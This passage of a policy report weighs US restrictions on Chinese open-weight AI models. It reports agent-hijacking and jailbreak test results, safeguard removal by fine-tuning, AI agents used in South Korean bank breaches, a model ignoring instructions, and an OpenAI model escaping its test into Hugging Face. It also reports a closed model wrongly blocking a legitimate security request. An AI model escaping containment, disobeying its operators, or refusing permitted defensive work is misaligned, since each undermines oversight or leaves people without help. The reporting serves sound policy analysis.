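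A newer Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 31 publicly known attacks, with four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. CAISI chose the most effective attack for each combination in advance, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system invent new attacks, but for only one task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

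DeepSeek's poor result therefore seems to reflect how well the company had trained its models at the time. A model isn't this easy to hijack just because it is Chinese or open-weight. However, the developer of a closed model can add filters around it and improve them after an attack.

American models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and every model was hijacked at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An attacker who hijacks a well-defended American model may therefore be able to use the same attack on a weaker Chinese one.

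An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne.

### Weak and removable safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and Chinese developers have often done this less thoroughly than American ones. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals. The American models answered 8%.

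In CAISI's July 2026 results, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models.

Other Chinese models released in 2026 had no stricter safeguards against hacking. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the refusals hardly slowed the testers. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic has a commercial reason to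 publish that comparison, but the government tests of other Chinese models also found weak safeguards.

Zhipu had GLM-5.3 evaluated by vetted security partners during the two weeks before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register for the models most capable of cybersecurity work.

Better training would not solve the problem, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The House report says GLM-5.3's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny. American open-weight models have the same weakness. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

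The White House also blames distillation. In the April memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. A model trained on another model's useful answers can pick up its skills without learning to refuse harmful requests. But GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, so at least one of the accused developers has built in some safeguards.

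On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory whose title, as the NSA gives it, mentions only distillation campaigns against American developers. The agencies called the campaigns "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The advisory is sometimes cited as a warning against using Chinese models, but its accusation is about how six companies obtained some of their models' abilities. That accusation is not evidence that a downloaded model spies on its user or contains a backdoor.

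Low prices may matter to criminals as much as weak refusals do. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford to try many more targets at that price.

In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a researcher who said that many real-world attacks made with AI were not very good, because attackers still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. Events in South Korea that autumn made this less reassuring.

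### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, several South Korean banks and other financial institutions were breached within days of each other. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the breaches affected at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, and called them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin 119 and Hana 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). The data exposed at Shinhan included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

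Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-made program that uses AI to look for weaknesses in a network and plan an attack. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that CrowdStrike found the attacker had also used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and two American products, xAI's Grok 4.6 model and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. As of early October, nobody had identified the attacker, and police did not know whether a group was involved.

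The House committees call the case an "early warning". It is good evidence that criminals use Chinese open-weight models against real targets. The evidence that these models determined the outcome is much weaker, because the attacker combined Chinese and American tools and the public accounts don't establish which were decisive.

The case also shows that control depends on who runs the model. xAI could close the attacker's account, and so could DeepSeek or Zhipu if the attacker was using their own online services. If the attacker had downloaded the Chinese models, nobody could have switched them off.

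South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack easily. The country's financial authorities responded by considering whether to loosen rules that separate bank networks from the internet, so that banks could use AI to defend themselves.

### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

A company can keep using a model it has downloaded, but it may not get the next version on the same terms, as the newer Chinese licences show. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. If a company were cut off in this way, its model would no longer get fixes from the developer and would slowly fall behind its competitors' models.

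The House committees argue that Beijing wants this dependence. Their report says China's State Council has called for an open-source AI system with "international influence", and quotes researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warned that wide adoption would give the Chinese Communist Party leverage over other countries.

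The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment. Small and rural carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because replacing a model involves no work on cell towers. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately. The committees reply, reasonably, that a radio is easy to find, whereas a company may have a renamed Chinese model inside software it bought from someone else.

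Any foreign supplier could create this kind of dependence, and open weights make it less severe. The developer of a closed model can withdraw the version a customer is already using, as happened to Fable's customers in June. If a company has its own copy of a Moonshot or Alibaba model, the developer can only withhold the next version.

### Closed models can fail too

In the public letter that CEPA describes, Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others denied that closed models are inherently safer. Many of the signatories would lose from a ban. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Hugging Face hosts the models.

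The events of 2026 support much of the argument anyway. Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. The Korean attacker used Grok. A closed model could also contain a backdoor, which outsiders would find even harder to discover. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers, but it had to test the American models through cloud services.

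The letter is less persuasive about what happens after a failure. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable within weeks and applied it to every customer at once. Zhipu can publish a safer GLM, but it can't recall copies of the old one that people have already downloaded. OpenAI signed the letter, but in August its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with near-state-of-the-art cyber capabilities.

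### What a domestic ban would change

A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would reduce some of these risks much more than others.

| Risk | Effect of a US ban |
|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Large if the ban covers Chinese apps and online services, small if it covers only downloaded weights |
| Slanted answers | Fewer in American products, no change abroad |
| Less secure code | Removes faults specific to these models, but their replacements also write flawed code |
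| Planted backdoors | Removes one possible source, but not outsiders who poison training data |
| Hijacked agents | Helps only if companies switch to models that resist better |
| Criminal misuse | Very little |
| Dependence | Ends it for companies that comply, but forces them to switch at once |

The ban would do least about criminal misuse, where the evidence of actual harm is strongest. An attacker in another country could still download the weights, remove the safeguards and attack an American hospital. A criminal in the United States, already breaking more serious laws, could do the same. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that freely available models are already extremely useful for a range of offensive tasks, and a ban can't retrieve copies that people already have.

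A ban without an exception for security work could make defence harder. Fasano and colleagues criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards but acknowledge that its abilities also help people secure their own systems. Under such a ban, an American bank could not legally test its network with the same model that an attacker was using against it.

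## What could the government legally do about Chinese models?

In general, an American company may download a Chinese open-weight model, alter it and sell products built on it. The restrictions in force in December 2026 applied to government agencies and some of their contractors, but not to other private users.

The administration has considered going further. In 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of Axios' reporting from July. Officials also discussed an order on hosting, Entity List designations and public warnings. These plans stalled when some officials objected out of concern for innovation, but several of those officials have since left. By July 2026 the administration reportedly preferred to discourage Chinese models through purchasing rules, threats of Entity List designation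 and publicity about security flaws, an approach one source called "slower and more durable" than a ban.

### Warnings and disclosure

Agencies need no new legal power to publish warnings, but companies can ignore them. Axios reported that the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office considered an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. The only result so far is the September advisory on distillation, which is about how Chinese developers obtained their models' abilities. A bill that advanced in Congress around the same time would publicise the risks of Chinese models and promote American open ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

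A disclosure rule would put more pressure on companies. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. In November it was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb responded that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models".

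Neither office has an obvious power to impose such a duty on every company. The Securities and Exchange Commission can require public companies to tell investors about important risks, but that would not cover most start-ups. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that lies about where its model came from, though silence is not necessarily deceptive. A rule for all companies would probably need a statute.

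A disclosure rule would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually allow a requirement to state plain, uncontroversial facts about a product. But in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that made companies describe certain products as not found to be "conflict free". Requiring a company to say "this assistant uses Qwen" would be much safer legally than requiring it to say "this assistant may endanger national security". Even so, a company challenging the rule would point out that officials wanted to shame it.

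Disclosure also works only if companies know what they are using. A business that buys software with a renamed Chinese model inside could honestly report that it has none. According to Smalley, the House committees' November report recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components inside a product, and a standard for recording where models come from. Suppliers would then have to pass on information that their customers can't easily discover themselves.

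### Government devices and contracts

Governments have the most freedom over what they buy and what their own employees may use. Early in 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek on state devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists the risk of Chinese government access to user data among the reasons for Virginia's order, which also covers state networks. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed device bans that would include other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A state's IT department can enforce these bans by blocking an app or website, but may not notice a Chinese model inside an American product.

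The annual defence act passed in December 2025 restricted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had. DHS dated the order 24 July 2026 but published it only in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*).

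The order relies on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act lets a council of agencies recommend excluding a supplier, and the heads of Homeland Security, Defense and national intelligence can then order the exclusion. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) describes the first such order, which excluded the software company Acronis AG from intelligence contracts.

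Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the DeepSeek order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency can't avoid the order by buying an American product built on DeepSeek's weights. Agencies had 60 days to ask CISA for an exception, for example because removal would disrupt essential work. If that period began on the date on the order, it ended about four weeks before the order became public.

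DHS's reasons are mostly about data. It cited DeepSeek's servers in China, the information the company collects from users, and security flaws in its iPhone app. These reasons don't apply to a copy of the weights running on an American server, but DHS added that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

The order covers only DeepSeek and its affiliates. In September, Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. The No Adversarial AI Act would ban the use of models from all foreign adversaries in federal systems, but Congress had not passed it by October, when the Select Committee on the CCP promoted it in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A narrower Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive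 agencies*, covers the DeepSeek application and its successors.

The House committees want to bar Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny. The annual defence bill would be an obvious place for such a ban. AI was prominent in both chambers' proposals for the 2027 bill, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026), but the bill had not become law by 8 December.

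Agencies can also control models through contract terms. On 19 October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, introduced a new clause for products whose language models handle government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that contractors must check their subcontractors and report material violations within 72 hours. The clause doesn't apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems. It also sets requirements for the origin and foreign control of some open models, but contractors need not pass these on to subcontractors.

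Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they sell or use an excluded product. After the Acronis order, lawyers writing in the National Law Review complained that nobody had explained what counted as prohibited "use". Even so, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. This makes procurement rules easier to enforce than most of the alternatives, because the people most likely to know about a renamed model have a reason to report it.

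A recent ruling strengthens the government's position. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the federal appeals court in Washington read the 2018 act broadly when it upheld the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. A Chinese developer would probably find it harder than Anthropic did to overturn an exclusion.

### Duties for hosts and limits in critical infrastructure

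The president probably could not have imposed both parts of the hosting order considered in 2025, the security guarantee and the liability for breaches, without Congress. The Commerce Department can attach security conditions to some foreign technology under its supply-chain powers, but an executive order can't normally give private customers a new right to sue, though they may already have claims under their contracts or state negligence law.

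Legal duties on companies that host Chinese models would be fairly easy to enforce, because a few large companies provide much of the country's cloud computing and regulators know who they are. The government could require them to keep records, test models and limit what a model can connect to. But no host could guarantee that a model is secure, since no test can rule out a hidden backdoor. Requiring such a guarantee would therefore work much like a ban on hosting, and would push companies that have enough equipment into running the models themselves, where regulators have less oversight.

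The committees also recommend keeping Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. No single agency can require this in every sector. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves binding security standards for the electricity grid, the Transportation Security Administration can issue directives to pipeline operators, and banking regulators examine how banks manage their suppliers. Other sectors, such as water, have weaker federal oversight of cybersecurity. Each regulator would have to define which functions are high-risk, since a model that can switch off part of a power grid is far more dangerous than one that summarises the utility's emails. Inspectors could then check for compliance. As of December, this was only a recommendation.

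### Would the Entity List cut off American users?

An Entity List designation would not cut off American access to a Chinese developer's open-weight models, because the list restricts exports to the named company, not downloads from it. Export rules also generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. Despite this, press reports often describe designation as a way to cut off American access to a developer's models. Axios did so in August, and *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* repeats the claim.

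The Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, but the House Homeland Security Committee notes that the company's model weights are still public. CAISI, which is part of Commerce, has used them.

A listing can still affect some dealings with the developer. An American company would need a licence to send it controlled chips, or to share unpublished technical work covered by the export rules. Customers using the developer's online service would have to keep controlled information out of their prompts. Many companies would avoid a listed supplier to protect their reputation, even where the law allowed them to use its models. The threat of listing could therefore be effective against companies such as Alibaba that do business around the world, but a listing would not make an American's downloaded copy of Qwen illegal.

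### Sanctions for distillation

Treasury Secretary Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Reuters reported in November that officials had not yet taken such action.

The Treasury has two main routes to sanctions. A 2015 executive order, later amended, allows them for cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires the president to sanction foreign companies that knowingly take part in significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft is likely to threaten national security, the economy or financial stability.

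It is uncertain whether distillation counts as trade-secret theft. The developer sells its model's answers to customers, so an individual answer is hardly a secret, and American trade-secret law permits ordinary reverse engineering. But the law also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. The government's best argument would be that the fake accounts gave Chinese companies large-scale access to knowledge that the developers were trying to protect. The government would still have to identify the secret and show that a particular company took it.

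Blocking, the most severe sanction, would freeze a company's property in the United States and bar Americans from most dealings with it. This would stop customers from paying for a developer's online service or negotiating a commercial licence. It would not interrupt any payments from Airbnb or DoorDash, because neither had paid a Chinese developer.

Freely published weights are harder to block. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction certain cryptocurrency software, because nobody could own it, change it or keep others from using it. Similarly, developers can't recall weights once they publish them. The government could respond that Alibaba still holds legal rights in Qwen and licenses it to users, which nobody did with the software in that case.

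The committees also recommend penalising "illicit extraction", their term for distillation without permission. Prosecutors could treat the use of fake accounts as fraud, but they would struggle to bring defendants from China to an American court. American developers can close the accounts immediately, though. The longest part of the committees' recommendations is on sharing threat information and strengthening defences. If Anthropic identified a group of fraudulent accounts, for example, it could warn OpenAI before the same people moved there. Competitors may need legal protection to exchange this information, since it can include customer details.

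### A ban on transactions

The Commerce Department's strongest existing power comes from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019. It lets the department block or set conditions on transactions in information technology from companies subject to a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, if the government finds that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The department's rules list China as a foreign adversary and define transactions to include acquiring, installing and using software.

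The department can investigate a particular supplier or write a rule for a whole class of technology. In an investigation, it gives the parties 30 days to respond to a proposed decision and should normally finish within 180 days. Violators face civil fines of more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and deliberate violations can lead to prison.

Commerce first used this power to ban a supplier's software in 2024, when it stopped the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus products in the United States. It also barred other companies from reselling Kaspersky's software or building it into their own products. People who already had the software could legally keep using it but would no longer get updates. A similar decision about Qwen could stop American companies from selling products based on it while leaving existing copies legal to use.

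Commerce was more lenient with open software in its January 2025 rule on internet-connected cars. The rule restricts certain Chinese and Russian software but generally exempts open-source code, unless a company has modified it for its own product and not shared the changes. If Commerce treated model weights the same way, a researcher could use Qwen freely, but a company selling a private, customised version could not.

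Both the order and the rules depend on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which has limits. The act covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Alibaba's copyright and licence terms may give it an interest in an American's copy of Qwen, but the case is weaker for a free download than for a purchase.

IEEPA also bars the president from regulating, even indirectly, the import of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. Congress listed publications, films and compact discs as examples. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because the app carries videos and other such materials. Companies using a Chinese model could argue that its weights are published information, since they are files of numbers that researchers study and share. The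 government would reply that businesses use the weights as working software, much as they used Kaspersky's. No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights, so any ban based on IEEPA would face a serious legal risk.

Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a separate statute, as it did with TikTok in 2024. That statute also lets the president act against other apps controlled by foreign adversaries, but only those with more than a million monthly users who can share content with each other. A file of model weights does not meet those requirements, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot does.

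### The First Amendment

Even an act of Congress would have to respect Americans' right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign mail it considered communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The mail held back included a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. The Court held that even the small burden of returning the card violated the addressee's rights.

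The TikTok ruling of January 2025 is more helpful to the government. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or face a ban. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted that Congress was trying to stop a foreign adversary from collecting sensitive data about some 170 million Americans. Since that aim did not depend on what people said on TikTok, the Court used a less demanding test than it would for censorship.

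A ban on DeepSeek's app could rely on much the same reasoning, because the app sends users' data to China. That reasoning would not support a ban on model weights run on computers in the United States, because the developer never receives the data. To ban the weights, the government would need to rely on another danger, such as insecure code or hidden behaviour, and show that the ban did not restrict much more speech than necessary. A limit on using Chinese models to run power stations would be far easier to defend than a ban on downloading them for research.

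Officials would weaken their case if they justified a ban by citing Chinese Communist Party narratives in the models' answers, because a judge would be more likely to treat the ban as an attack on disfavoured ideas, as in *Lamont*. Companies would still have to persuade the court that a model's weights or answers count as protected speech, which is unsettled.

### What happens to a renamed Qwen model?

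Suppose a software company in Ohio downloads Qwen from an American website. It trains the model further on rented servers, renames it Buckeye, and sells it as a customer-service assistant to a bank, an electricity company, and a federal agency.

In December 2026, the company could legally download and fine-tune the model and sell Buckeye to the bank and the electricity company. No general federal rule required it to mention Qwen. The DHS order would not stop the sale to the agency, because Alibaba makes Qwen. If Buckeye were based on DeepSeek, a civilian agency would have to remove it or get an exception. The GSA clause could add conditions if the contract included it and the assistant handled government data.

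The other measures would affect different parts of this business:

| Measure | Download and fine-tuning | Sale as Buckeye | How officials could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | No legal effect | No legal effect | No enforcement |
| Required disclosure | Only if the rule covers internal use | Yes, if it covers altered models | Company records and whistleblowers |
| Federal procurement ban on all Chinese models | Only for work under a federal contract | Stops the sale to the agency | Contract certifications and audits |
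| Duties on hosts | Covers the rented servers | Covers a host that runs Buckeye for customers | Inspections of cloud companies |
| Critical infrastructure limits | No | Stops high-risk uses at the electricity company | Inspections by the sector's regulator |
| Entity List designation of Alibaba | No | No | Checks on exports to Alibaba |
| Blocking sanctions on Alibaba | Uncertain for free weights | Uncertain, but stops payments to Alibaba | Bank records |
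| Transaction ban | Yes, if it covers acquisition and use | Yes, if it covers products built on Qwen | Demands for company records, and technical tests |

The new name would not exempt the company from a rule that covered altered models, but it would make violations harder to find. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's weights close to their original values, so an investigator with both sets of weights could often tell that one model came from the other. A customer who sees only Buckeye's answers would have much less evidence. IEEPA lets the government demand records about transactions it regulates, but officials would first need a reason to suspect the company.

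The company could also use Qwen's answers to train an American open-weight model and sell that model instead. Buckeye would then contain none of Qwen's weights, though it might still behave like Qwen in some ways. A ban would have to state whether such a model counted as Chinese. If the model did count, investigators would need the company's training records, because comparing the weights would not reveal the connection to Qwen.

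## Should the United States restrict Chinese open-weight models?

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the House chairmen behind the November report, want Chinese models out of federal systems and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. Their main recommendations do not include a general ban, though their reasons would support one. Officials discussed much harsher measures in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

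### The case for restriction

The chairmen argue that a cheap foreign technology is easiest to remove before it has spread. The House Homeland Security Committee cites network equipment from Huawei and ZTE and drones from the Chinese company DJI as examples. By the time the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025, police departments, farmers and power companies already relied on DJI's. The delay over network equipment was expensive. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the $5 billion removal programme began with only $1.9 billion in funding and is still unfinished after six years.

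This argument doesn't depend on proof that the models are dangerous. If the cost of removal rises with every new user, a government that waits for a confirmed backdoor will act when removal costs the most. Delay also makes the models harder to identify, because suppliers rename them. DoorDash can still list the Chinese models it has deployed, but after a few more years of suppliers adapting and reselling them, many companies may not be able to.

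Low prices are another concern, because American companies with open models have to compete with free, state-supported ones. bturtel raises this concern in *Flooding the AI Frontier* and also warns that if good free models are always available, more engineers will specialise in adapting them and fewer in building one from scratch. The essay compares this to the decline of American machine-tool making, which left too little expertise to bring factories home even where that made economic sense.

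In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) doubts that this counts as predatory pricing, which is normally profitable only if the seller can later raise prices enough to recover its losses. A laboratory can't raise the price of weights it has already given away, but it can charge for other things. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, K3's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue that sell access to hosted models to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot's revenue from its own paid service has reportedly tripled since K3's release. But Moonshot competes with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and as long as several Chinese developers give models away, none of them can raise prices very far.

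The last argument for restrictions is that American customers are rewarding theft. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not ...". If Kratsios is right about the distillation, an American company that builds on K3 helps Moonshot profit from work that Anthropic paid for.

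Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models. In Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says that Fable probably came out too late to contribute to K3's training. Fable went on sale five weeks before K3 appeared, and Anthropic switched it off for nearly three of those weeks. Moonshot also earns nothing directly from a company that downloads the weights and runs them itself. It gains a reputation, and perhaps paying customers later, so the argument about rewards applies more to its online service and its licences than to free downloads.

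### Does the Huawei comparison hold?

Part of the comparison with Huawei holds. Like the carriers that bought Huawei equipment, Airbnb had sensible commercial reasons for its choice. Sharma notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of a Huawei backdoor being used for state espionage, and argues that Huawei had power because its customers had to keep coming back to it. Suppliers of open-weight models may have power for the same reason, since their users have to return for new versions.

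The physical part of the comparison with network equipment fails. To replace a model, a company only has to choose another one, test it, and adjust the software and prompts around it. A company that fine-tuned the old model loses that work but can reuse the training examples. A network supplier also usually maintains the equipment it sells, whereas a company can run downloaded weights without further contact with their developer.

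The most important difference for the argument about acting early is how long the products last. A carrier may use a radio for a decade, so each purchase adds to the equipment that somebody must later remove. Companies change models much more often, and few would choose DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025 for a new product today. They will therefore stop using many of the current Chinese models without a government programme. The replacements may also be Chinese, which would continue the dependence, but the cost of leaving need not grow every year as it did with Huawei.

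That could change if hardware and tools are designed around a Chinese model. DeepSeek said in August 2025 that it had designed a model's data format for the next generation of Chinese chips, and chips from eight Chinese companies could run its spring 2026 model on the day it came out. For now, according to Sharma, adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days. American companies mostly use Nvidia's chips, so the danger is greater in countries that are still choosing their equipment.

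DJI may be a better precedent than Huawei for deciding what a restriction should cover. The government restricted new drones but let people keep flying existing ones. A similar rule for AI would let companies keep the version of Qwen they have but stop them from adopting the next one, because Alibaba's influence comes from new versions. This would be much less disruptive than a removal programme, but it would also encourage companies to keep using old models after safer versions came out.

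Huawei's history is a good reason to find out where Chinese models are used and to keep them out of systems that are slow to change, such as power grid controls. It does little to justify removing them from a delivery company's customer service, where most would be easy to replace later.

### What a ban would cost small companies

Start-ups that use these models organised against a ban in the summer of 2026. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports that almost 200 companies, including the investor Y Combinator, wrote to President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick through a new group, the Little Tech Association. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions. Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die", CEPA reports.

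A hypothetical start-up shows when a ban would hurt. Suppose it has hard programming work that would cost $20,000 a month on GPT-5.6 Sol. CEPA puts the price of K3 at half of Sol's, so the same number of tokens would cost about $10,000. Suppose it also has routine customer-service work that costs $4,000 a month on GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model. In the government's tests of DeepSeek V4, described earlier, V4 cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini. The monthly bills would be:

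| Work | Chinese model | Cheap American model | American frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming | $10,000 (Kimi K3) | Probably not good enough | $20,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Routine customer service | $1,880 to $5,640 (DeepSeek V4) | $4,000 (GPT-5.4 mini) | More than the work needs |

The bills are hypothetical, but the ratios between them come from comparisons made in spring and summer 2026. A ban would raise this start-up's spending on programming by $10,000 a month, which over a year is roughly an engineer's salary. It would raise spending on customer service by at most $2,120 a month, and might reduce it.

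The loss on programming could also be smaller than it looks, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. If K3 needed 50 percent more tokens than Sol, the start-up would save $5,000 a month, not $10,000. Stout cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson's general point that the cost of completing a task matters, not the price of a token.

Doshi's prediction therefore looks exaggerated for companies that only send prompts to a Chinese model. It is more believable for those that change a model's weights and run it themselves, because they can't do that with a closed American model.

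A ban would also reduce competition. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argues that it would entrench the leading laboratories at the expense of smaller companies. Even customers who never use Qwen benefit from it if OpenAI and Anthropic keep prices down for fear of losing those customers. The low price of Chinese models, which the House chairmen complain about, saves start-ups money now but makes it less attractive to build the next American open model. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much of today's saving to give up for a domestic supplier later.

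### Security work, isolation and retaliation

In July, OpenAI's model escaped its test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards wrongly classified the request as hacking and blocked it. The company then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate and respond, according to *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

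The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that restrictions would make Chinese models "opaque to us while leaving them available to everyone else". Congress could address much of this concern by exempting researchers and government evaluators. But Hugging Face was an ordinary company dealing with an emergency, so the exemption would also have to cover corporate security teams, which are hard to distinguish from other business users.

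If the United States restricted Chinese open-weight models, developers elsewhere would keep using them. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that this would put American researchers at an inherent disadvantage. American software companies might also find it harder to sell to foreign customers who had built their systems around Qwen or Kimi.

Two Chinese commentators, the trade researcher Zhou Mi and the technology analyst Ma Jihua, also expect restrictions to be hard to enforce. Both are quoted in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Zhou adds that American companies benefit from the models. Beijing wants its models to spread, which is a reason to discount state media on the subject. However, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants much tighter controls on chip sales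 to China, also sees little use in a ban, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing the models.

China could also retaliate, and Semafor reports that Beijing has vowed to do so if the United States sanctions its AI companies. China showed that it has strong means to retaliate in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths, the metals that many manufacturers need for magnets. The two governments' talks on AI safety could suffer too. China's response would probably depend on the measure. A federal purchasing rule would cost Alibaba almost nothing, while asset-blocking sanctions would threaten its business around the world.

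### What the large companies want

Nvidia published the industry letter described earlier, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July with about 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. More than 230 companies and organisations eventually backed it. The letter, which does not mention China, asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

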